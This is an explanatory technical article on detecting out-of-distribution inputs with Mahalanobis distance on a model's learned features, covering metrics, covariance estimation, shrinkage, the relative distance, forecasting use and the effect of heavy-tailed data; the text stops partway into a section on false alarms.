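# Out-of-distribution detection with distance scores on learned features, and its failure under heavy tails

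## What does it mean for an input to be out of distribution, and why hand it to a human?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of identifying inputs to a machine-learning model that come from a different source than its training data. Most models have no such check. A network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs returns "cat" or "dog" for a photograph of an aeroplane, and a network that forecasts river levels returns a level even when the upstream gauge is sending faulty readings. Both failures result from assuming that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls the closed-set assumption. A detector flags inputs for which this assumption seems to fail, so that a person can look at them before anyone acts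 on the model's answer.

One widely used detector measures how far a new input lies from the training data in the model's internal representation, and flags the input if that distance is large. The method assumes that the data follow a bell curve. Rain, wind and floods fit this assumption badly, because very large values occur far more often than a bell curve predicts, and a forecaster most needs to get those values right.

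The training distribution is the process that produced the training data. It determines which situations arise, how often, and how the measurements in them are related. We can't observe it directly because a training set is only a finite sample from it. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from that same process and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. An input can therefore look very odd and still be ID, or look ordinary and be OOD.

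Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers from the previous layer into a new list of numbers. The list that reaches the final layer, often hundreds or thousands of numbers long, is called the feature vector, or the features. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, write a classifier as f(x) = g(h(x)), where h turns the input x into features and g turns the features into one number per class. Detectors tend to compare features rather than raw inputs because two photographs of the same cat may share almost no pixel values and still have similar features.

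Researchers usually classify OOD inputs by what has changed. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to a class the model wasn't trained on, such as the aeroplane above, so every answer the model can give is wrong. Under covariate shift, the right answer is still available, but the input looks different, for example because of a different camera, a different hospital or heavier noise. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that most research deals with semantic shift. In forecasting, a changed instrument or a new river basin seems closer to covariate shift.

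OOD inputs can also be divided into near-OOD and far-OOD by how closely they resemble the training data. For a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) lists iNaturalist (plants and animals) as near, and handwritten digits and house numbers as far. The labels depend on the training set. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier replaced hand-made labels with three grades based on measured distances, the same house-number images were "mid" for models trained on the small CIFAR image sets and "far" for a model trained on TinyImageNet.

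The boundary between ID and OOD is also partly a choice. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened the test images of a ten-class image model step by step. The model's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%, but there is no clear point in the data at which the images became OOD. Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs*, base the choice on the detector's purpose. An example of a known class from a new source is ID if the detector is meant to find new classes, and OOD if it is meant to find new sources.

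### A score and a threshold

Every detector gives each input a score, which is a higher number for stranger inputs, and raises a flag when the score exceeds a threshold. Salehi and colleagues treat choosing the score and setting the threshold as separate problems. A badly placed threshold can produce too many flags or none even when the score is good, and no threshold will work if the score ranks familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike. Developers commonly set the threshold on a calibration set, which is ID data kept out of training. If they set it so that 95% of those inputs pass, they accept that one familiar input in twenty will raise a flag.

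Two gauges on one river can illustrate what a distance score does. Each day is a point, with the upstream level on the horizontal axis and the downstream level on the vertical axis, both rescaled to have mean zero and standard deviation one. High water upstream usually means high water downstream, so the points form a long, thin cloud tilted along the diagonal. The mean is the centre of the cloud, and the covariance describes its shape, which depends on how widely each level varies and how closely the two move together. A Gaussian, the bell curve extended to several dimensions, is fully determined by its mean and covariance. Its points are densest at the mean and thin out very fast across nested ellipses.

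Suppose the correlation between the gauges is 0.9. On one day, both gauges read two standard deviations above average. On another, the upstream gauge reads one standard deviation above average and the downstream gauge one below. The first day is twice as far from the centre in straight-line distance (2.8 against 1.4). The Mahalanobis distance, which divides the deviation in each direction by the data's spread in that direction, reverses the order. Its square is about 4 for the first day and 20 for the second. The first day is a high-water day like others before it. On the second, water has passed one gauge and apparently not the other, which almost never happens and may mean a blocked sensor. Learned features have hundreds of axes instead of two, but the idea is the same.

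### How researchers grade a detector

Papers on OOD detection often report two numbers. The first, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, with ties counting half. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and a random score has an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing scores but less informative for someone who has to run a detector at one particular threshold.

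The second, FPR95, is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set to let 95% of ID inputs through. Lower is better, and a score no better than chance has an FPR95 of 95%, compared with an AUROC of 50%. A detector can look much better on one metric than on the other. In a test on synthetic networks containing nodes of an unseen class, Cai and colleagues found a detector with an AUROC of 61.1%, somewhat better than chance, that still let through 91.6% of the OOD nodes.

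The name FPR95 can be misleading. It stands for "false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate", and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) specifies that the "positives" are the ID inputs. A false positive is therefore an OOD input that the detector failed to flag, whereas an operator who complains of false alarms means familiar inputs that were flagged. Some papers use the operator's sense. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, sets its threshold to catch 95% of the anomalies and then counts the clean inputs that are flagged. Figures from the two conventions are not comparable.

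Suppose a forecasting centre handles 1,000 familiar inputs and 20 unfamiliar ones, using a detector with an FPR95 of 40%. The detector raises false alarms on 50 of the familiar inputs and misses 8 of the unfamiliar ones, so 12 of its 62 flags are correct. That proportion can't be calculated from AUROC or FPR95 alone, because it also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are.

### New, rare and wrong

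A person who receives a flag may take it to mean that the input is new, that the event is rare, or that the prediction is wrong. These properties don't always occur together in practice, so the four constructed forecasting cases below keep them separate.

Suppose a storm hits a region that sees one this strong once in twenty years. The model's forty-year training record contains two like it, and the forecast is good. The storm is rare but not new, and it comes from a thinly populated part of the training distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such outliers need not indicate a shift. A distance score may well still flag it, because the storm lies far from the mean. Such storms are extremes, which are rare, large events that belong to the process the model forecasts, whether or not its training data contain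 one like them.

A technician replaces a humidity sensor with one that reads a little high, and on a mild, dry day the model forecasts fog that never forms. The weather is ordinary, but the input is new to the model because the sensor has changed.

Suppose an agency starts using its flood model in a neighbouring valley that contributed nothing to the training data. The slopes and soils differ, but the water behaves much as it did in the valleys the model learned from, so the forecasts remain accurate. A detector would be correct to flag the input as out of distribution, but the flag would be of little use to the forecaster. Guérin and colleagues measured a similar case with brightened photographs. At the first step of brightening, the model still got four in five images right, so a detector that rejected the whole batch would have thrown away mostly correct answers.

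The last case is the hardest for a distance score to catch. On a summer afternoon, showers may break out on either side of a ridge, and the training data contain hundreds of such afternoons, split about evenly between the two sides. The forecast is wrong about half the time, even though the input is familiar and the event is common. More data of the same kind would not help, because the measurements do not determine which side gets the showers. Guérin and colleagues count errors on familiar inputs among the most dangerous for a safety system, because a detector that checks only for unfamiliar inputs misses them.

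They conclude that a monitor exists to stop wrong predictions, that newness is only a stand-in for wrongness, and that researchers should grade monitors on the errors they catch. The detectors could stay the same, but the new definition of success can change which detector ranks higher. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) compared two scores, the model's highest class probability and a gradient-based score called GradNorm. With every validation image counted as ID, the class probability did 27.54% worse on FPR95. With only the correctly classified images counted as ID, it did 16.55% better. The usual grading had penalised it for giving suspicious scores to images that the model got wrong. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* records an alternative definition under which an OOD input is one to which the model cannot, or should not, generalise.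 That definition makes wrongness part of what "OOD" means, but it also makes the term depend on the model as well as on the data.

### Deferral, and the trouble with a model's own confidence

Deferral means passing a case to a human instead of using the model's prediction. It belongs to a family of methods, dating back to at least 1970, that let a model decline to answer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to decline. Ambiguity rejection covers inputs like the afternoon of showers, where the model cannot recover the right answer from what it has. Novelty rejection, which distance scores are used for, covers inputs too unlike the training data, because the training set never covered them, a sensor broke, conditions drifted, or somebody built the input to deceive.

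When the model declines an input, somebody still has to produce a forecast. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) stresses that the human expert may be wrong too, so deferral helps only if people do better than the model would have on the cases they receive.

The model's own confidence is an unreliable way to pick those cases. A classifier ends with an operation called the softmax, which turns its raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to one, and people read the largest of them as confidence. But the softmax divides the whole total among the classes the model knows, leaving nothing for "none of these". In Li and colleagues' example, the cat-and-dog classifier can label an aeroplane with high confidence if the aeroplane happens to have some feature that separates cats from dogs.

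*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this problem affects a large class of networks, those that use the ReLU, an operation that replaces negative values with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and acts as a linear function inside each. An input moved outward along a straight line eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, each class's output changes at its own constant rate, so the gap between the top class and the others grows without limit and confidence tends to 100%. This happens in almost every direction, under a mild condition on the network's weights.

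The proof needs inputs that can grow without bound, and pixel values are bounded. On ordinary images the overconfidence is less extreme but still serious. Hein and colleagues' model for the ten CIFAR-10 classes had a mean confidence of 0.95 on its own test images and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of those classes. A threshold that accepted 95% of the test images also accepted 78% of the house numbers. Training the network to give low confidence on noise images reduced that to 12%, with no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-100, whose images look much more like the training data, the same training reduced the share accepted only from 71.5% to 71.1%. Newer models still have this problem. Across 14 image classifiers, Li and colleagues found that scores computed from the model's outputs accepted on average more than 60% of OOD inputs when the threshold was set to accept 95%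 of in-distribution inputs.

A distance score uses the network's features instead of its softmax output, but it still depends on which features the network learned from its training task. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The task hadn't required features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the two groups overlapped in feature space, and the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.537. They also fitted a linear classifier to both ID and OOD features, an advantage no real detector has. On a hard near-OOD test, its AUROC was still more than five percentage points below perfect, even with the largest model they tried. A non-linear classifier might close some of that gap, but only if it also saw the OOD examples in advance.

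## How is the distance score computed from a model's features?

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) describes the method that most later work follows. The method takes a trained classifier, leaves it unchanged, and describes where the features of its training data lie. The first three steps happen once, and the last two happen for every new input.

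1. Run every training input through the network and keep its feature vector z, usually from the layer before the output.
2. Average the vectors of each class c to get its class mean, μ_c.
3. Subtract from each training vector the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from all the remainders together. In symbols, Σ is the average of (z − μ_c)(z − μ_c)ᵀ over the training set, where c is the class of each input.
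4. Compute the new input's squared distance to every class mean, d_c(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c), and keep the smallest as its score.
5. Flag the input if its score exceeds the threshold.

Step 3 subtracts the class means because the gaps between classes would otherwise count as spread, and inputs that fall into those gaps would score as less distant. The classes share one covariance matrix mainly so that there is enough data to estimate it. The networks that Lee and colleagues used produce up to a few hundred features, and a covariance matrix for 512 features has 131,328 separate entries. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class to estimate them from, or 50,000 if the classes share one matrix.

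Suppose a model has two features and two classes, with class means (0,0) and (0,2) and shared covariance diag(4, 0.25). The two features then vary independently, with a standard deviation of 2 along the horizontal axis and 0.5 along the vertical axis.

From the mean of the first class, the point (3,0) has a squared distance of 3²/4 = 2.25, and the point (0,1.5) has a squared distance of 1.5²/0.25 = 9. The point (0,1.5) is closer to the mean in ordinary distance, but it lies three standard deviations away, while (3,0) lies only one and a half away. If the features were Gaussian, 95% of the class would fall within a squared distance of about 6, so a threshold of 6 would flag (0,1.5) and accept (3,0).

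Adding the second class reverses the order of the two scores. The point (0,1.5) is one standard deviation below (0,2), so its score drops from 9 to 1. The score of (3,0) stays at 2.25, because its distance to the second class is 18.25 and the score uses only the smallest distance.

### Why a classifier might have Gaussian features

The method assumes that the features are Gaussian, but nothing in it makes them so. Lee and colleagues motivate the assumption with a connection between Gaussian classes and the softmax. Suppose the features of each class c follow a Gaussian with its own mean μ_c and a shared covariance Σ. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each class by comparing the class densities at a feature vector z. The logarithm of every density contains the same quadratic term, −½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z, which cancels in the comparison. This leaves a linear function of z for each class, with weights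 Σ⁻¹μ_c, plus a constant. Exponentiating these functions and scaling them to add up to one gives exactly a softmax.

So Gaussian classes lead to a softmax classifier. Lee and colleagues reason in the other direction and suggest that the trained network's features "might" be Gaussian too, since it ends in a softmax. But many other distributions lead to the same softmax. In the two-class example, with equally common classes, the log-odds of the second class against the first are 8y − 8, where y is the vertical coordinate, so the horizontal coordinate has no effect. We could replace the Gaussian in that coordinate with any other distribution that is the same in both classes and independent of y, including one that produces enormous values far more often, and every class probability would stay the same. A softmax classifier can therefore be flawless with almost any tail along the directions that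 the classes share, but the distance score depends on the spread in every direction.

As an empirical check, they also assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean in Mahalanobis distance. This matched the accuracy of the softmax on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (the house-number photographs). The result is decent evidence that the class means are in sensible places, but it provides little evidence about the tails, because comparing the distances to two classes cancels the same quadratic term as before. Later measurements count against the assumption, and Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, describe severe violations of it.

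### The original results, and what later work kept

Lee and colleagues added two techniques to the basic score. The first changes every pixel by a small fixed amount before the image is scored, in whichever direction reduces the distance to the nearest class. This tends to reduce the distance more for ID images than for OOD images, which widens the gap between the two groups. The second technique computes a distance at each of several layers of the network, using that layer's own means and covariance, and combines the distances in a weighted sum. A small classifier learns the weights from examples of ID and OOD images.

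Their step-by-step test used a network trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the OOD set. They compared against the highest class probability and ODIN, a score that softens the softmax and perturbs the input.

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 89.9% | 67.5% |
| ODIN | 96.7% | 13.5% |
| Distance on the last features | 93.9% | 45.5% |
| Distance with input perturbation | 98.3% | 7.7% |
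| Distance with combined layers | 98.4% | 8.6% |
| Distance with both | 99.1% | 3.6% |

The bottom row was the best published result in 2018, and the full method also detected most kinds of adversarial image (images altered slightly to fool the classifier) better than competing methods did. But the basic distance alone performed clearly worse than ODIN. Most of the advantage came from the two additions, both of which have settings to choose.

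Lee and colleagues chose the settings for their main results using 1,000 images from the same OOD set that they then tested on. An operator who doesn't know what kind of OOD inputs to expect can't do that. The researchers therefore also tuned the settings on adversarial images and reported that the method held up. It did in many of their tests, but for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the FPR95 rose from 8.1% to 58.1% on images of house numbers and from 9.1% to 43.4% on LSUN, a set of scene photographs.

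Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, came closer to real use by tuning the detector on one OOD set and testing it on another. With the same kind of network and the same training set, the detector's AUROC on LSUN was 98.2% when they tuned it on LSUN, but 43.4%, worse than guessing, when they tuned it on house numbers.

Later work has mostly dropped both additions and computes the distance only from the features of the layer before the output. *MahaVar* (2026), for example, describes the standard detector this way, with class means and one pooled covariance computed from those features.

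### The distance as a sum over directions

The matrix formula hides which parts of a feature vector raise the score. Any covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which the training data are uncorrelated. Each eigenvector u_i comes with an eigenvalue λ_i, which is the variance of the data in that direction. If a_i is the length of the new input's deviation from the class mean along u_i, the squared distance is

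d_c(z) = a₁²/λ₁ + a₂²/λ₂ + … + a_D²/λ_D,

where D is the number of features. In the two-class example the eigenvectors are simply the axes. For the two river gauges with a correlation of 0.9, they are the two diagonals, with variances 1.9 and 0.1. The day on which both gauges read two standard deviations high deviates along the first diagonal, and scores 8/1.9, or about 4. The day on which they disagree deviates along the second, and scores 2/0.1 = 20.

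Dividing by the variance makes each direction add about 1, on average, to the score of a familiar input, however much the training data vary along that direction. A direction that accounts for a ten-thousandth of the total variance therefore contributes as much, on average, as one that accounts for half.

Kamoi and Kobayashi used this sum to investigate why the method works well even though they found its assumption of a shared covariance implausible. The final layer of a classifier compares features largely by their angle, so each class tends to stretch outward from the origin in its own direction, and no single covariance can fit them all. For a network with 512 final features, trained on CIFAR-10, they split the directions into the nine with the largest variance, which held about 70% of the total variance, and the other 503.

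A simple classifier that used only the nine high-variance directions reached 94.1% accuracy, the same as with all 512, while one that used the other 503 reached 20.5%. The low-variance directions were more useful for detecting house numbers. The distance over those 503 directions had an AUROC of 94.1%, compared with 93.9% for the full distance and 88.1% for the distance over the nine. Ordinary straight-line distance, which the high-variance directions dominate, had an AUROC of 89.3%.

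The network plausibly compresses training images along directions it doesn't need for classification, but compresses unfamiliar images less. For example, suppose the training data have a standard deviation of 0.1 along one such direction and the OOD inputs have one of 0.3. Both spreads are too small to noticeably affect a straight-line distance. In the Mahalanobis sum, however, that direction contributes 9 on average for OOD inputs and 1 for training data, and hundreds of such directions add up. If this is right, the score works because of features that the classifier barely uses, and the softmax argument explains little of its success.

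The result doesn't hold for every model or every kind of OOD input. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, repeated this kind of analysis on large pre-trained image models, adding directions from either the high-variance or the low-variance end and recomputing the FPR95 each time. One Vision Transformer did best with mainly the low-variance directions. Some models came close to their best result with a few high-variance directions, and others needed nearly all of them.

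The same sum helps explain why an anomaly can be easy to detect at one layer and undetectable at another. Each layer has its own features, and therefore its own eigenvectors and variances. An anomaly raises a layer's score only if it moves that layer's features along directions in which the training data vary little. For example, a small grey patch on an X-ray disturbs the fine local patterns that early layers respond to, but later layers may have averaged it away.

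Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) documented the pattern in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection*, although they fitted a separate covariance for each class and didn't explain the pattern in terms of eigenvectors. They added grey squares or white rings to chest X-rays and measured the distance after every operation in the network. The squares were easiest to detect in earlier layers, the AUROC for rings peaked at a different depth, and detection was poor at the last hidden layer.

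They then tested real anomalies. For a network trained on scans without any medical devices, the AUROC for detecting scans with pacemakers was 57.1% at the last hidden layer and 75.1% at the best layer. For a network trained only on men's scans, the AUROC for detecting women's scans was 55.6% at the last hidden layer and 72.2% at the best layer, which was not the same layer as for pacemakers. The researchers chose the best layers by looking at the OOD results, so these best-layer figures are an upper limit. Summing the distances at all layers except the last hidden one does not require OOD results, and it still reached 71.4% for pacemakers and 70.3% for women's scans. Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend running several detectors at different depths and flagging an input if any detector flags it, which means the operator must set several thresholds.

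Some anomalies lower the score. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tested the distance on altered recordings of brain activity. The distance detected resampling, shuffled channels and a changed reference electrode better than scores based on the network's predictions did. But it did worse than chance at detecting a high-pass filter, which removes slow waves, so the filtered recordings tended to score lower than the untouched ones. Every term in the sum measures a deviation from the mean, and an alteration that removes variation from the signal could easily shrink those deviations. In a forecasting system, a sensor stuck at a typical value might go unnoticed for the same reason.

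### Estimating the covariance from too little data

The small variances matter most to the score, and they are also the hardest to estimate. With n training vectors and one mean, the estimated covariance can have non-zero variance in at most n − 1 directions. If there are more than n − 1 features, the matrix is singular and has no inverse. Software can substitute a pseudoinverse, which ignores the directions with zero estimated variance. The score then stays the same however far a new input is from the mean along a direction in which the training examples didn't vary.

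Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, separated this problem from that of poor features. They trained a language model with 768 features to sort requests to a chatbot, using five examples per class, or 60 in total. With a covariance estimated from those 60 examples, the distance had an AUROC of 85.0% and an FPR95 of 75.4%. When they kept the same network but estimated the covariance from about 30,000 examples, the AUROC rose to 98.9% and the FPR95 fell to 4.9%, so the features were already good enough. Most of the gain in AUROC came with the first 400 examples, about half the number of features.

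Even when the covariance matrix has an inverse, the distances can be misleading. Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, drew 5,000 training points from a Gaussian in 2,000 dimensions, fitted a Gaussian to them, and found that fresh points from the same source lay much further out than the training points. By standard theory, the squared distances of the training points average exactly 2,000, one per dimension, because the covariance was fitted to those points. Fresh points average about 2,000 × 5,000/(5,000 − 2,000), or roughly 3,300. A threshold set from the training distances would therefore flag nearly every familiar input, which is a good reason to set it on a calibration set.

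Setting the threshold on held-out data removes the false alarms but doesn't restore the lost sensitivity. In the same simulation, inputs whose mean had shifted by 8 units were indistinguishable from fresh familiar ones with the smaller training sample, but began to separate from them with 50,000 training points. Shifts of 32 units stood out even with the smaller sample. Poor estimation therefore impairs the detection of near-OOD inputs first, so a detector that does well on a far-OOD benchmark may still be affected. The Minimum Covariance Determinant, an estimator designed to resist outliers, made the gap between training and fresh points even wider.

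The usual remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance with a much simpler one:

Σ_α = (1 − α)Σ + α λ̄ I.

Here I is the identity matrix, λ̄ is the average of the eigenvalues of Σ, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The eigenvectors don't change, and the variance along each one moves towards the average. A direction with an estimated variance of zero now has a variance of α λ̄, so departures along it count towards the distance again. Developers can set α by hand or use the formula of Ledoit and Wolf, which chooses the value that minimises the expected squared error of the whole matrix. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) uses this formula for a system that locates objects in images, citing the poor conditioning of the raw estimate. *COMBOOD* (2026) uses a simpler variant that adds a constant multiple of I to the covariance without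 first scaling the covariance down.

Talur and colleagues found that shrinkage helped greatly when data were scarce. With three classes and five examples of each, shrinkage with α = 0.1 raised the AUROC from 71.4% to 94.9%. The Ledoit-Wolf formula also gave 94.9%, and keeping only the variance of each feature gave 94.8%. With 150 classes and ten examples of each, or 1,500 examples for 768 features, shrinkage made no difference (96.1% either way).

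Shrinkage can make the score miss inputs it would otherwise flag, as the two-class example shows. The variances 4 and 0.25 average 2.125, so with α = 0.1 the horizontal variance falls from 4 to about 3.8 and the vertical one rises from 0.25 to about 0.44. Measured from the first class, the squared distance of (3,0) barely changes, from 2.25 to 2.36, but that of (0,1.5) falls from 9 to 5.1, below the threshold of 6. Shrinkage reduces the influence of low-variance directions most, because their estimates are the least reliable, but Kamoi and Kobayashi found the signal in those same directions. The Ledoit-Wolf formula chooses α to make the covariance matrix accurate, which may not give the best detection.

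Sharing one covariance across all classes is a way to cope with scarce data. Maciejewski and colleagues compared it with using a separate covariance for each class and with using variances alone. None of the three was best on every benchmark, and on some benchmarks Euclidean distance did better than the Mahalanobis distance.

### The relative distance

Even a well-estimated distance often works poorly for near OOD. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) traced the problem to the way the sum treats all directions equally. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10, which also contains small photographs of everyday things, as the OOD set. The AUROC was 75%. The OOD images had clearly larger distances than familiar images in the 120 directions with the most variance, but looked the same in all the others. Those other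 directions still contributed to the total, and their random variation hid the difference.

Different test images probably explain why Kamoi and Kobayashi found the signal in the low-variance directions instead. They tested on images of house numbers, which differ from the training images in both style and content. The CIFAR images share a style, so the differences between them probably lie in the directions that the network uses to tell objects apart.

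A simulation by Ren and colleagues shows how dimensions that don't distinguish OOD points can hide a difference in one that does. Two classes have means at −1 and 1 along the first of 1,024 dimensions and are identical in all the others, with a standard deviation of 0.25 throughout. The OOD points have means at −3 and 3 along the first dimension, eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean, which adds 64 to their squared distance. The other 1,023 dimensions add about 1,023 to the squared distance of every point, whether in-distribution or OOD, with a standard deviation of about 45. This variation can hide the difference of 64, and the AUROC was only 83%.

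Their repair is to fit one more Gaussian, this time to all the training data with the class labels ignored, and subtract the distance to it. If μ₀ and Σ₀ are the mean and covariance of the whole training set, and d₀(z) is the squared distance they define, the relative distance is

r(z) = min over c of d_c(z) − d₀(z).

Up to a constant, this score compares how well the closest class Gaussian fits the input with how well a single Gaussian for all the training data fits it. In a dimension where all classes have the same distribution, the two Gaussians are almost the same, so their contributions cancel, which removes the noise from that dimension. In the simulation, the AUROC rose to 100%.

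The gains on real data depended strongly on how the network had been trained. The figures below are AUROCs from Ren and colleagues. The pre-trained image and chatbot networks were trained on large general collections, and the pre-trained DNA network on unlabelled DNA sequences from the benchmark. The fine-tuned networks were trained further on the labelled ID classes.

| Near-OOD test | Network | Plain distance | Relative distance |
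|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | Trained from scratch | 74.9% | 81.0% |
| | Pre-trained Vision Transformer | 67.2% | 79.9% |
| | The same, fine-tuned | 94.4% | 93.1% |
| Requests to a chatbot | Pre-trained BERT | 75.5% | 92.0% |
| | The same, fine-tuned | 97.9% | 97.6% |
| Bacterial DNA | Trained from scratch | 53.1% | 69.0% |
| | Pre-trained BERT | 48.5% | 60.4% |
| | The same, fine-tuned | 55.9% | 72.0% |

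Fine-tuning removed the relative distance's advantage over the plain one on the images and the chatbot requests, but not on the DNA sequences. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning turns most features into ones that distinguish the classes, which leaves little noise to subtract. Janiak and colleagues found a similar pattern with newer image models, where the relative distance usually beat the plain one and helped most for models that had been pre-trained but never fine-tuned on ImageNet.

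In the DNA test, as the network trained from scratch went from 50,000 to 500,000 steps, its test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, but the AUROC of the plain distance fell from 66.2% to 53.1%. The relative distance improved with accuracy and then levelled off. A developer who picks the most accurate version of a network may therefore get worse detection from the plain distance.

The subtraction can also cancel distance that correctly marks a point as unusual. In the two-class example, if the classes are equally common, the mean of all the data is (0,1). The horizontal variance is still 4, and the vertical variance is 1.25, which is 0.25 within the classes plus 1 for the gap between them. The point (0,0) is itself a class mean, so its plain distance is 0. Its distance to the overall Gaussian is 1/1.25 = 0.8, so its relative distance is −0.8. The point (30,0) is fifteen standard deviations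 from that class mean. Its plain distance is 225 and its distance to the overall Gaussian is 225.8, so its relative distance is also −0.8, and no threshold on relative distance can separate the two points.

This happens in any number of dimensions. The overall covariance equals the shared class covariance plus the scatter of the class means, and with C classes that scatter spans at most C − 1 directions. The relative distance therefore depends on at most C − 1 linear combinations of the features, or at most nine for a model with ten classes and 512 features. Under the Gaussian model, the same combinations determine the class probabilities, so a shift of any size in the features has no effect on the relative distance if it doesn't change those probabilities.

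Ignoring some directions seems to help the relative distance detect near-OOD inputs, because those directions held mostly noise. It looks much riskier when the goal is to detect a faulty gauge or an unprecedentedly large storm. If the horizontal feature in the example tracked total rainfall, and rainfall varied in the same way in both classes, the relative distance would not change with the amount of rain.

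### A forecasting model without classes

A model that predicts a river level or a wind speed has no classes, so there are no class means to measure from. The simplest adaptation is to fit a single Gaussian to all the training features and score a new input by

d(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where μ is the mean of all the training features and Σ their covariance around it. Kamoi and Kobayashi proposed this as the marginal Mahalanobis distance. They were working with classifiers and threw away the labels on purpose, to see whether the score needed them. Against house numbers it didn't, and the AUROC was 93.9% with or without the classes. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) uses the same formula for a system that controls simulated robots, where the features describe the robot's state at each moment, with a small multiple of the identity added to the covariance.

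The single Gaussian does less well on near OOD data. Ren and colleagues tested it on their CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set and got an AUROC of 52.9%, close to chance, compared with 75% for the version with classes. With the two datasets swapped, the single Gaussian reached 83.8% and the version with classes 88.5%.

Part of the reason is that a single Gaussian covers the gaps between clusters. In the two-class example, the single Gaussian is centred at (0,1), so that point scores 0, the most familiar score possible. But (0,1) is two standard deviations from either class mean, where the data between the clusters is thinnest. The point (0,0), in the middle of a cluster, scores 0.8 and is therefore rated less familiar. Measuring from the class means ranks the two points correctly, with a score of 4 for (0,1) and 0 for (0,0). A flood model would have the same problem if its features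 formed one cluster for days with snow on the ground and another for days without. A day with contradictory snow readings could fall between the clusters and be scored as familiar.

The relative distance can't fix this on its own. Without classes, the "nearest class" is the whole training set, so the formula subtracts a distance from itself and gives zero for every input. To use it, a forecaster would have to divide the training data into classes by regime, such as snowmelt, long frontal rain and short thunderstorms. A new input doesn't need a label, because the score uses the nearest regime. But the relative distance responds only to departures along directions that separate the regime means, so what it can detect depends on the choice of regimes. The plain distance to the nearest regime also handles the gaps between clusters, and it responds to departures in every direction. It needs enough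 days in each regime to estimate its mean, and it relies on one covariance to describe the spread in all of them.

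## What do heavy tails do to a distance fitted under a Gaussian assumption?

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as that value grows. The tail of a Gaussian falls faster than an exponential. The usual heavy-tailed alternative is Student's t distribution, which has a similar symmetric bell shape but a tail that falls only as a power of the distance from the centre. The degrees of freedom, ν, set that power. With ν = 3, values beyond 20 are about eight times rarer than values beyond 10. The t distribution is the Cauchy distribution at ν = 1 and approaches the Gaussian as ν goes to infinity (*An adaptive ensemble filter for heavy-tailed distributions*, 2023).

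The table compares how far above the mean a value must lie, in standard deviations, to be exceeded with a given frequency.

| Exceeded once in | Gaussian | Student t, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.28 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 2.33 | 2.62 |
| 1,000 | 3.09 | 5.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.75 | 59.6 |

The Gaussian and t distributions are hard to tell apart down to tail probabilities of about one in a hundred, and a histogram of a few hundred days of data could fit either. Going from a tail probability of one in a thousand to one in a million raises the Gaussian quantile by less than two standard deviations but multiplies the t quantile by ten.

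### False alarms

If the features are Gaussian, the squared distance is the sum of the squares of D independent standard Gaussian numbers, one per eigenvector of the covariance, so it follows the chi-squared distribution with D degrees of freedom. With ten features, 1% of squared distances exceed 23.2, so a developer who assumes the features are Gaussian can set the threshold there and expect to flag 1% of familiar inputs. Chi-squared thresholds are common in statistics. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) uses the value that 97.5% of Gaussian data would fall below.

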